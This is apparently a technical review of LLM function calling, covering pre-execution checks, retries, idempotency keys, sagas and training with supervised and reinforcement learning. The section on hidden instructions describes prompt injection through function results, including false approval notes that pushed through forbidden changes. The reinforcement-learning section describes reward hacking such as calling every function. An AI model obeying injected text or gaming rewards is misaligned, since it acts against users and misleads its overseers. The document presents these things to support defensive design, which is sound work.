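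**Independent calls.** The ten models that got every task right with JSON also did so with code, so this test shows no difference between the two formats for most models. Longer lists did show a difference for Claude Sonnet 5, which drops JSON calls beyond about 70. With JSON, it completed 75% of the lists of 72 and none of the lists of 100, but with code it completed all of them. This limit depends on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 JSON calls without dropping any, although the paper calls it a structural limit of JSON calling. Code used fewer tokens than JSON once a task needed more than about 26 calls. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

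**128 schemas.** The paper's abstract says that code "holds stable" when the input contains 128 schemas while JSON loses 2.3%, and its introduction says that code improves by 5.5%. Both averages match the results table, but each compares a format with its own score when the model had only the relevant schemas:

| Average over 14 models | Relevant schemas only | 128 schemas |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 83.6% | 81.3% |
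| Code | 72.6% | 78.1% |

Code therefore scored lower than JSON in both conditions. The three models with the line-break fault account for about 92% of code's improvement, and the other eleven gained 0.6 points on average. JSON's score fell by less than 3.2 points, the value of one of the 31 tasks. This test gives no reason to prefer code for large catalogues, although keeping schemas out of the input, as Cloudflare does, may still help.

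Together, the results suggest that recent large models write correct calls about equally well in either format, though the benchmark's scoring has flaws, which a later section covers. The stronger reasons to use code are the savings in tokens and time that Anthropic and Felendler et al. measured with functions that return real data.

### Which format to use

| | Use JSON calls | Use a script |
|---|---|---|
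| Number of calls | One or two | Dozens, or a loop over a list |
| Size of results | Short, or the model must judge each one | Long, with only a few fields needed |
| Side effects | Purchases, deletions, messages | Searches and calculations |
| Model strength | Untested, or often writes broken scripts | Writes working scripts for the developer's own functions |

If the rows point to different formats, side effects should take priority, so a purchase should be a JSON call even at the end of a long task. The next consideration is model strength, which a developer can measure by running the same real requests in both formats. If the model writes code well enough, the number of calls and the size of the results determine whether a script is worth its overhead. For tasks with about three to twenty calls, the size of the results probably matters more than the number of calls.

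A system can also use both formats in one task. To find the cheapest day in March, the model could write a script that searches all 31 dates and returns the three cheapest flights. It would then read the results and write the booking as a JSON call. Anthropic and OpenAI support this with the `allowed_callers` setting, which the developer attaches to each function. In the travel system, scripts could call `search_flights` and `get_weather` but not `book_flight`. Anthropic describes the setting as guidance for the model, so the calling program should also reject any booking whose `caller` field names a script.

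## Checking calls before they run and recovering when they fail

The model only writes a call, so the calling program can still stop it. Before running `book_flight`, the program can make five checks and stop at the first failure:

| Check | A booking that fails | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function exist? | `buy_ticket("0412")` | Returns an error with the available names |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | No `passenger_name`, or a `flight_id` written as the number 412 | Returns an error that names the field |
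| Do the values obey the business rules? | A 210-euro fare when the limit is 200 | Returns an error that states the rule |
| Does the user have permission? | A ticket charged to a colleague's travel budget | Refuses, and allows no retry |
| Has a person confirmed it? | A non-refundable ticket that the user has not approved | Shows the details and waits |

This order puts the checks that take the least work first, and nobody has to approve a call that the program would reject. Strict schemas already prevent most unknown names and arguments of the wrong type.

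The program should take the facts for these checks from its own records. The fare should come from the search result and the user's identity from the login, because the model could get either wrong.

### Business rules and permissions

Developers can't assume that a function enforces the rules for its use. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out an example in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark's written airline policy includes two warnings that the booking API does not check the airline's cancellation rules.

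A call to a permitted function can still be unauthorized. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the example of a money transfer that exceeds the policy's limit. A call can also use a permitted function on a record that belongs to someone else.

Developers can write many of these rules as ordinary code. *NOMOS* (2026) cites an earlier result in which four handwritten checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses 45 rules for 43 functions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The corrections matter because a proof can't show that a rule matches what the company meant.

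Code that sees only the arguments can't check everything. A booking looks the same whether or not the user agreed to it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier results. Their system has a second model read the whole conversation before any call that changes data. It either approves the call or returns a message saying what is missing, such as an offer of insurance. These are the shares of 50 airline tasks that each model completed in all four attempts:

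| Model | No extra check | Code that checks arguments | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The argument checks blocked legitimate changes, which cut Claude's success on tasks that required a change from 50% to 19%. The second model's advantage was much smaller in retail and telecoms, where it added only one completed task out of 114 in each with GPT-5.4. A model can also misjudge a call, so it makes sense to keep limits such as the maximum fare in code and use a second model only for rules about the conversation.

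For sensitive actions, *LEANGUARD* requires a fresh confirmation that works only once. If the user approves flight 0412 for Anna Berg at 164 euros and the model then writes a booking for flight 0377, the old approval doesn't count. The program should build the confirmation message from the call's arguments, because if the model writes the message, the user may approve something other than what will run.

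### Instructions hidden in results

A function can return text that someone else wrote, such as a web page, an email or a hotel review, and that text can contain instructions. The model receives this text in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Training can teach a model to treat the two differently, but nothing in the input enforces the distinction, so the model may act on a stranger's instruction as if the user had given it. Permissions therefore belong in the calling program, because a sentence in a hotel review can't change which account the user has logged in to or which functions the program will run. Giving each task only the functions and data it needs also limits the damage. When Kang and colleagues put a false note of prior approval in function results, forbidden changes went through in 11 of 96 runs without their checker and 2 of 96 with it.

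### When a call is too uncertain to run

A call can pass every check in code and still be wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own probabilities can reveal such calls. They ran eight open models (0.5 to 12 billion parameters) on 1,000 single-turn requests from the Berkeley benchmark and excluded the few outputs a parser couldn't read.

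The simplest good score adds up the model's uncertainty about each token:

*u* = −Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. Suppose every token in a booking call is nearly certain except two, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The whole call then has a probability of about 0.63, and *u* is about 0.46.

Other methods sample the call several times and measure how much the samples disagree. If a share *q*ₖ of the samples makes call *k*, the entropy is

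*H* = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ.

The entropy *H* is zero if all ten sampled calls are identical, and 0.61 if seven book flight 0412 and three book 0377. One version of this method, called semantic entropy, also weights each group of calls by the model's probabilities.

The researchers scored how well each method separates correct responses from wrong ones, again by AUC:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 0.76 |
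| Sum over meaningful tokens only | 0.78 |
| Least likely token | 0.72 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.74 |
| Prompting the model to judge its own call | 0.68 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 |

The "meaningful" tokens are those where the model has a real choice, such as a function name or a value. Leaving out the other tokens made no statistically significant difference to the AUC.

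Sampling took about ten times as much computation and did slightly worse. Models usually assign high probabilities to the tokens in a call, averaging 0.97, compared with 0.71 when they answer ordinary questions. Repeated samples therefore tend to contain the same mistake. In one case, every sample from a Qwen model included an argument that didn't belong, `year=1882`. With more varied sampling, the method did about as well on requests that the functions could serve, but it still took the same extra computation.

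**A worked threshold.** On requests that needed several calls and offered extra functions, holding back the least certain 30% of responses raised accuracy among the rest from 79% to 86%. For 1,000 responses, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 790 | 210 |
| Run | 602 | 98 |
| Held back | 188 | 112 |

The threshold stops 112 of the 210 errors, compared with 63 if the program held back 30% of responses at random. But it delays 188 correct responses, and 98 wrong ones still run.

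Suppose a person reviews all 300 held-back responses and catches the 112 errors among them. If each review costs *q* and each error costs *L*, the threshold costs 300*q* and saves 112*L*, so it is worthwhile when *L* is more than about 2.7 times *q*.

The program should hold back a single call with probability *p* of being correct if (1 − *p*)*L* > *q*. If a ticket costs 164 euros (*L*) and a review costs 2 euros (*q*), that means any booking with *p* below 98.8%. Few bookings would pass, so it is simpler to have the user confirm all of them. Uncertainty scores are more useful for calls where a mistake would cause a moderate loss, such as changing a seat.

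This rule also needs accurate probabilities, and Ye and colleagues found that the probability of the whole call was usually too low. A developer can correct it by checking how often logged calls with a given probability were right. Many of the strongest commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so developers can only use methods based on sampling.

**Internal states.** With an open model, a program can also check its hidden states for signs of error. The probe described earlier does this for single parameters. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do it for whole calls in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. They train a small network on the last layer's states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket to predict whether the call matches the reference. The calls were mostly to calculators for finance, health and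 shopping.

| Model | Wrong calls flagged | Correct calls flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 18% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 24% | 74% | 83% |

The headline accuracy of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, as the last column shows. For Qwen, a detector that flagged nothing would have been more accurate, even though it would have caught no errors.

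Healy and colleagues report that their detector finds more wrong calls than repeated sampling for all three models, but their figure for the detector is an average over correct and wrong calls. When only wrong calls are counted, sampling three times found more than the detector for GPT-OSS (79%) and Llama (73%) and fewer for Qwen (45%), with almost no false alarms. The detector's advantage is speed, since it needs no extra samples. For Llama and Qwen, the sampling figures also imply a different share of wrong calls from the detector's figures, so the two methods may not have been given the same test. Healy and colleagues did not compare their detector with token probabilities, which take just as little compute and need no training, so those are worth trying first.

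### Error messages and retries

When the program rejects a call, the model needs to know what to change. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured how much this information helps. Two small models had to plan the moves in 50 short text adventure games, with up to four attempts per game. After a failed plan, they received one of four kinds of feedback:

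| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% solved | 16% solved |
| Which command failed, and where | 36% | 18% |
| The same plus valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same plus valid alternatives, as JSON | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain came from listing valid alternatives, and the format hardly mattered. Suppose the model passes a flight number to `book_flight` instead of an ID. A helpful result would be:

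```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_04",
  "output": "Not booked. 'XY311' is a flight number. The flight_id for XY311 is '0412'."
}
```

Listing alternatives in an error message is riskier when the user should make the choice. If flight 0412 has sold out and the error lists three others, the model may book one that the user never saw. The program should require the user to confirm the new flight before the booking runs.

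A proposal for the Model Context Protocol recommends returning validation errors to the model. It reports that when a user gave only a day and month, the coding tool Cursor typically sent a date in 2024, then repeated the same call three times because the model wasn't told why it had failed.

Showing the model the error doesn't always help, though. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of models on search tasks, found that generating a new call without mentioning the error worked better, because models that saw the error often repeated the same invalid query. The paper gives no figures for this. A program can safely retry a rejected call this way because the call never ran.

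Retries need a limit. In a subset of 15 games, Ray and Goyal found that models with only the original error message solved no more games with eight attempts than with four. Anthropic states that Claude retries an invalid call two or three times before apologizing to the user, but the program should keep its own count. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) sets one repair budget for the whole task, which prevents a model from using up three attempts on each of 20 calls. The right response also depends on the failure:

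| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Invalid argument | Return the error and allow two or three corrections |
| Rate limit | Wait, then resend the same call without involving the model |
| No permission | Stop, and tell the user |
| Search timed out | Retry |
| Booking timed out | Find out whether it took effect before retrying |

### When a call times out after taking effect

Suppose the airline issues Anna's ticket but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The program receives only a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived. Retrying would be right if the request had been lost, but here it buys a second ticket. As Wang argues in *Callability Is Not Operability*, reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice when both cases look identical to the model.

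**Idempotency keys** make it safe to retry. The program attaches a unique key to the booking and sends the same key with every retry. The airline's server stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the first ticket instead of issuing another. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key like this:

*k* = hash(agent, action, arguments, time period)

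The program has to reuse this key on later attempts, so it is safer to create it once, when the user confirms the purchase, and store it with the pending booking. If the program recomputes the key each time, a retry in the next time period gets a different key, and so does a call in which the model has changed "Anna Berg" to "Berg, Anna".

**Checking the outcome** is the alternative when a server doesn't support keys. After an unclear failure, the program waits briefly and looks for the booking. It reports success if the booking exists, retries if it doesn't, and waits and looks again if the answer is unclear. The program also has to check the details, because a booking for the right flight may have the wrong passenger.

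The same paper tested this procedure, together with keys, in a simulator that injected timeouts, delayed updates and partial failures. An agent using Gemini Flash-Lite did two office tasks, with 25 runs for each condition and at most one retry per call. These are the shares of runs with a duplicated action:

| Fault level | Customer task, immediate retry | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, immediate retry | Invoice task, check first |
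|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison favors the method, because the prompt for the other agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The success scores are also puzzling. The customer task requires exactly one welcome message, yet the checking agent had 100% success even at the high fault level, where 20% of its runs duplicated something. Either the agent duplicated other actions or the success score missed some repeated messages.

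In a separate run, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and retrying and 58% for retrying immediately. The difference between 80% and 72% could be chance, but checking clearly contributed more than retrying. Duplicates can still occur because a server may take a few seconds to show a new booking, and a program that checks too early finds nothing and buys again. Keys are therefore the better protection wherever the server supports them.

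### Undoing a half-finished sequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then email the details to a colleague. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but no car is available. Restarting the agent from an earlier point in the conversation would not cancel either booking.

Database designers have a method for this called a saga. Each step has a compensating action that reverses it, and after a failure the program runs these actions in reverse order. In this example, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against leaving the choice of these actions to the model, because the model might pick the wrong compensating function or pass the wrong arguments. The developer should pair each function with its compensating function in advance.

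A saga can't recall an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort actions by whether the program can reverse or delay them:

| Type of action | Example | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps for a fee | Hotel booking | Runs it at once and cancels it if a later step fails |
| Easy to delay | Writing a local file | Holds it until every step has succeeded |
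| Irreversible | Sending an email | Holds it until every step has succeeded |

Researchers tested this with 500 attempts at a workflow that should have ended without an email. Atomix sent no emails, while a saga sent 400 and a system that restored an earlier state and tried again sent 200. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each function. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong type, Atomix sent 300, so the protection depends on the developer labeling types correctly.

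They also tested recovery on 30 retail tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault. With GPT-4.1, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or leftovers. Most other methods completed 0% to 7%, but restoring an earlier state reached 53%, effectively a tie with Atomix. The main advantage of Atomix is therefore its handling of irreversible actions.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design. It makes reversible changes on a copy of the data and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. Neither design can fully protect a task with two irreversible actions, because the first may succeed and the second fail. In that case, the program can only stop and report exactly what happened.

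It also helps to work out how to undo a call before running it. *POLAR* (2026) does this so that a person can inspect the recovery steps before approving the call. The travel system has no `cancel_booking` function, so it can't undo a ticket purchase and should book tickets last. Such planning is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some way of undoing actions in only 27 of 435 works.

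### Changes to a function's interface that help

Wang compared several of these remedies by keeping the task, model and failure the same and changing only what the functions offered the agent. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Change | In the travel example | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted calls can resume | The program asks for the status of booking request 17 instead of sending a new one | Recovery up 100 points |
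| The state of a call survives a crash | Request 17 is still on record after a restart | Recovery up 100 points |
| Repeats are harmless | The same key never buys two tickets | Duplicated actions down 57 points |
| Writes have conditions | Book only if the fare is still 164 euros and the user still has permission | Unsafe actions down 50 points |
| The agent can check the outcome | It looks up the ticket before reporting success | False final reports down 28 points |
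| Function descriptions load on demand | The agent searches the catalogue first | About 4,000 fewer tokens, with no loss in finding the right function |

The 100-point gains follow almost directly from the test's design, because Wang interrupted every call in those runs and the agents without the new feature had no way to continue. The figures therefore show that a remedy works when the failure it targets occurs, but not how often that failure occurs in practice. In a smaller test with a real database, the weaker interfaces allowed nine duplicated and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones allowed none.

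Being able to check a call's outcome reduced false reports by 48 points for DeepSeek and 35 for Qwen. It didn't reduce them for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious in its final messages. Resuming calls and keeping their state helped all three models equally. A stronger model can partly make up for a missing outcome check, but it can't recover a booking request that no system has stored.

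## Training models to call functions

Checks and retries contain a model's mistakes, while training can reduce how many it makes. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model practises on examples with known answers. This example comes from the end of the travel request, after the user has named the passenger:

| Part | Content | Target? |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas | `search_flights`, `get_weather` and `book_flight` | No |
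| Request | Book the cheapest flight under 200 euros, for Anna Berg | No |
| Earlier calls and results | Flight 0412 costs 164 euros, flight 0377 costs 210 | No |
| Next call | `book_flight("0412", "Anna Berg")` | Yes |

The model reads all four parts, but training only improves its prediction of the tokens in the last one. If *x* is the input and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the call, the loss is

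*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

If "0412" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 25%, the token adds 1.39 to the loss. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability, and at 90% the token adds only 0.11. The target excludes function results because a model trained to predict them might write flight prices itself instead of waiting for the search.

Chai and colleagues cut each conversation at every function call, so a conversation with four calls gives four training examples. They also point out that a model trained only on these examples is never trained to plan the rest of the task, because each example stops at the next call.

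### Granite: one dialogue, several exercises

To train IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling, Abdelaziz and colleagues used the same dialogues with a different instruction for each of the seven sub-tasks listed in the first section. One dialogue can therefore train the model on several tasks, such as writing the complete calls or only the function names.

The final mixture had 142,000 examples from six datasets. Weights determine how many examples come from each sub-task and dataset, but the paper gives only illustrative values. In its illustration, the examples are split 3:5 between function chaining and next-function prediction, and the chaining examples are split 2:3 between two datasets. Of 8,000 examples, 3,000 would be for chaining, with 1,200 from one dataset and 1,800 from the other. The six datasets covered the sub-tasks unevenly, and only one contained nested calls.

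The fine-tuning method was QLoRA, which compresses the model's original weights, leaves them fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the trained change is

Δ*W* = (α / *r*) · *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Granite used *r* = 8 and α = 32. For a matrix of 6,000 by 6,000, that means training 96,000 numbers instead of 36 million. Three passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00005, fitted on one machine with eight A100 graphics chips.

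These were the results in 2024, next to those of a strong larger rival:

| Average score | Granite, 20B | Command-R, 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Function names, six test sets (F1) | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Arguments, the same six sets (F1) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Function names, four multi-function sets (F1) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Exact sequence of names, the same four sets | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Granite was competitive for its size, but the paper can't show whether training on separate sub-tasks was the reason, because the other models had different base models and training data. A fair test would train the same base model on the same dialogues with complete calls as the only target, and Abdelaziz and colleagues don't report one. Granite's argument score may also be lower than it could have been, because they removed each parameter's type and the information about which were required in order to fit long function lists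 into its 8,192-token input.

### Generating examples and checking them

Older dialogue datasets cover only the functions they were built around. *APIGen* (2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a library of functions instead. The pipeline samples one or more functions and some example pairs of requests and calls, then prompts a language model to write new requests with matching calls. It then checks each new pair for correctness and relevance in several stages.

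Since the calls are in JSON, a program can reject any that don't parse or have invalid arguments. Judging relevance is harder, because a valid call may still not match the generated request.

ToolACE, another 2024 pipeline, simulates both the user and the functions to produce whole conversations. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) write in *Hammer* that ToolACE's eight-billion-parameter model rivalled the GPT-4 models of the time on the Berkeley leaderboard.

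### Hiding the function names

A model trained on such data can come to rely on familiar names. If `timeout` was always a number of seconds in training, the model may write 10 even when a new function's description requires the text "10s". Lin and colleagues prevent this with function masking, which replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings during training. A masked flight search could look like this, in simplified form:

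```json
{
  "name": "q7_xRb",
  "description": "Find one-way flights between two airports",
  "parameters": {
    "aK2": "Airport code where the trip starts",
    "mz9": "Airport code where the trip ends",
    "t0w": "Departure date as YYYY-MM-DD"
  }
}
```

The target call changes to match, becoming `q7_xRb(aK2="OSL", mz9="LIS", t0w="2027-03-03")`. The model can produce this call only by reading the descriptions. Lin and colleagues also randomise default values and move them into the descriptions.

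The best evidence for the method comes from comparing two models built on DeepSeek-Coder and trained on the same 60,000 APIGen examples. The model trained with Hammer's method had an average F1 score of 74.9% for complete calls, compared with 67.7% for xLAM-7B, which was trained without masking. The Hammer model did better on three of the five tests and worse on the two from API-Bank. It was also trained on 7,500 extra examples, so masking may not account for the whole gain.

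In a separate test on a small Qwen model, masking names in more of the examples slowed learning on the training dataset but improved results on a different one. Masking therefore makes most sense for a model that must handle functions it has never seen, and less for one that a company trains on its own fixed set. Newer models may also need masking less, since meaningless names did much harm to only one of the nine open models in the schema experiments described earlier.

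The 7,500 extra examples train the model to make no call when none of the available functions fits. In each, Lin and colleagues removed the correct function from the available ones and made an empty list the target output. When they raised the share of these examples, the model got better at abstaining but less accurate on requests that needed a call. They got the best overall result with a share of about 10%, but warn that the right share depends on the model and the data.

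### Training data for longer tasks

A model doesn't learn to plan from single calls, so Chen and colleagues built BUTTON, a pipeline that generates tasks with several steps. It starts with a simple task, such as finding the flight schedule from London to Edinburgh. It then adds a task that can run in parallel, such as getting Edinburgh's hourly forecast, and one that needs both results, such as finding the weather when the first flight lands. A language model writes the function descriptions only after these tasks are set. GPT-4o then plays the user, the assistant and each function, and the resulting conversation becomes training data. The simulated assistant can see how the task breaks down, but this breakdown is left out of the finished example.

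With 8,000 of these conversations and 100,000 general examples, Chen and colleagues trained four base models. They compared them with the standard instruction-tuned versions of the same models:

| Tasks with a correct final answer | GTA, standard | GTA, BUTTON | Tool-Query, standard | Tool-Query, BUTTON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 30.5% | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.1% | 27.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% |
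| Llama 3 70B | 40.1% | 43.5% | 31.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 27.3% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The gains are large for models that started badly, although Tool-Query has only 60 tasks. Having such data seems to matter more than the pipeline's elaborate design. When Chen and colleagues replaced either half of the pipeline with a single prompt, the success rate on Tool-Query fell by an average of 15% in relative terms. A drop of that size would still leave the small Llama model near 30%, far above its starting 5%.

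BUTTON filters out tasks that don't match their parts, but nothing checks the finished conversations. APIGen-MT, a 2025 pipeline that Chai and colleagues adapted for their own training data, creates an objective with the correct calls and their outputs before it simulates a conversation, so a program can compare the simulated result with the one created earlier.

### Reinforcement learning from checkable results

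Supervised examples show the model only correct histories, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives a simple score, or reward, for function calls:

*R* = max(0, 0.2*f* + 0.3*n* + 0.5*a* − 0.1*e*)

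Here *f* is 1 if a parser can read the output, and otherwise the whole reward is 0. The term *n* is the share of reference calls with a matching function name, and *a* is the average share of correct arguments in those matches. Invented arguments reduce *a*, and *e* is the number of surplus calls. If the right response is to make no call, the reward is 1 for abstaining and 0 for any call.

Applied to the booking for Anna Berg, the formula gives these rewards:

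| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The correct booking | 1.00 |
| The correct booking, written twice | 0.90 |
| The wrong flight, for Anna Berg | 0.75 |
| The wrong flight, for an invented passenger | 0.50 |
| A weather check instead | 0.20 |
| Unreadable JSON | 0.00 |

A model that buys a second ticket loses only a tenth of the reward, so a developer would have to raise that penalty. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) subtracts points when a model creates an item twice, fails to create a required one or invents a function name, because these errors would cause real damage in the office software it covers.

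Most of the recent work uses a method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at one request, and each attempt gets an advantage,

*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts earn 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 and 0. The mean is 0.50, and the advantages are about +0.8, +0.8, 0 and −1.6. Training then makes the model more likely to book the wrong flight for Anna, because that was the best attempt in the group. An all-or-nothing reward avoids this but gives all four attempts zero, so the model learns nothing from the request. Partial credit is useful early in training, when fully correct attempts are rare, but it can reward the wrong behavior:

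- **Calling everything.** A reward for including the needed functions, with no penalty for others, is highest when the model calls them all. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested this with chemistry functions. The F1 score for choosing functions was 33% with such a reward and 95% after the researchers added a term for precision.
- **Right details, wrong function.** If arguments earn credit separately, a model can call `search_flight_status` instead of `search_flights` and still score for the correct date. *MATCH* (2026) calls this "credit leakage" and ties the credit for arguments to the function's name, as the formula above also does.
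- **Right fields, wrong values.** One part of the reward in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) checks only which parameters the model has filled in. A search for the wrong date gets full marks from that part, so the researchers added a small bonus for correct values, which improved three benchmarks.

In longer tasks, a model can be rewarded after each turn or only when it finishes the task. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) found that plausible per-turn rewards can do far worse than a single reward for finishing, because once training had converted the rewards into advantages, they separated good runs from bad ones poorly. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a compromise in which only failed runs earn partial credit. A run that nearly succeeded then ranks above one that went wrong at once, and successful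 runs don't earn the same credit twice.

*ToolRL* (2025), an influential study of rewards, found that reinforcement learning without a supervised stage consistently beat supervised fine-tuning. A later comparison suggests that this may not hold for longer tasks.

### Simulating everything with a small model

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of practice runs, which a real service such as an airline's booking system won't accept. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, instead used Qwen3-8B, a free model with eight billion parameters, to simulate the whole environment. It generates the tasks, simulates the user and the function results, and gives each finished run a reward of −1, 0 or 1. The functions exist only as text descriptions. The next tasks become harder, with more functions, vaguer users or stricter judging, if the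 average reward in a batch rises above 0.5, and easier if it falls below zero.

Tang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't need to be accurate. A made-up forecast for Lisbon is good enough for practising choosing the weather function, filling in the city and reading the result. The argument is less convincing for bookings, because an inaccurate simulator might accept a `flight_id` that no search returned and reward the model for inventing one. When a stronger model rated parts of the simulation from 1 to 5, the function results got the lowest score, 3.8.

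These are the results when Qwen3-8B was also the model in training, along with those of ToolRL's method on the same model:

| Test | Before training | ToolRL | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, written by its authors | 87.8% | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Berkeley, from real users | 80.3% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Berkeley, multi-turn | 39.9% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 24.0% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
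| τ²-bench, retail | 43.0% | 16.7% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecoms | 15.8% | 14.0% | 17.5% |

Training a model to make better single calls doesn't guarantee better conversations. ToolRL's method, which trains on single turns, slightly improved single calls but greatly lowered scores on the retail conversations. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it also cut the Berkeley multi-turn score from 32% to 13%.

The simulated environment did better, and the multi-turn gain of 6.5 points is the most important result. The gains on τ²-bench amount to one airline task, three retail tasks and two telecoms tasks, which could easily be chance. The base version of Qwen3-8B rose from 8% to 84% on the first score, but much of that rise probably comes from learning the format, because the ordinary version already gets 88% without this training.

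The method is also sensitive to its settings. Of 16 altered versions, four left the model worse at multi-turn tasks than before training. Keeping the number of functions at its highest level from the start lowered the score to 27%. Tang and colleagues tested these versions on the Berkeley benchmark, also used for the main results, so the best settings may be partly tuned to it. A run without any function call always gets −1, which could discourage abstention, and the main results don't measure abstention.

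The small judge agreed with a rule-based scorer on 87% of 410 runs with mostly known answers, but 28% of the runs the judge approved were wrong by the scorer's standard. Tang and colleagues also checked 20 runs that the scorer had rejected and found that ten were correct. The scorer had been too strict in seven of these, and the reference was malformed in the other three. A reward based on exact matching can therefore penalize correct calls.

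Training took 30 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, compared with 170 hours for EnvScaler, which trains on simulated environments that commercial models wrote as code. But EnvScaler did better on four of the six tests with Qwen3-4B. The faster simulation looks most useful as a first stage, before practice on test copies of the real functions.

### Training a model to track its progress

PARL-MT, a system by Chai and colleagues, first uses supervised training on the checked progress summaries described earlier. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model chooses each call based on its latest summary instead of the whole conversation. The reward includes terms for format, schema and a correct final state, and subtracts a small penalty for every action.

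On τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, the averages over airline and retail tasks were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | PARL-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 25.5% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 46.7% | 49.5% | 51.9% |

On the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, PARL-MT gained only 0.8 to 2.1 points. Training on the summaries helped little without reinforcement learning, and following it with ordinary reinforcement learning left the largest model slightly worse than it was with no training. On airline tasks, the same model scored 42% when simply prompted to reason, compared with 38% for PARL-MT.

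The method needed only 200 training samples per benchmark, so it is easy to try. But the model was trained in the benchmarks' own simulated systems, so the gains may not carry over to other functions. The summaries also require an extra model output before every action. In a test on 50 conversations, the trained model averaged 23 steps instead of 27, a reduction too small to offset those extra outputs.

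### A small model or a large one

The tasks within one system can differ a lot in difficulty. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models on five kinds of model call in a working home-automation system. They used 280 cases based on a real household and a real office. None of the models had special training for the system. These are the overall scores and two of the five kinds:

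| Model | Controlling devices | Writing code | All five kinds | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 51% | 38% | 58% | $0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 96% | 84% | 88% | $0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 80% | 91% | $0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 94% | 90% | $3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 100% | 95% | $12.13 |

The Qwen and Gemma models ran on the researchers' own machine, and the last column doesn't include its price. The best of these models was clearly worse than the Claude models only at writing code. For device control, the gap between it and Sonnet 5 wasn't statistically significant, but Sonnet 5 did better in all five cases where their results differed.

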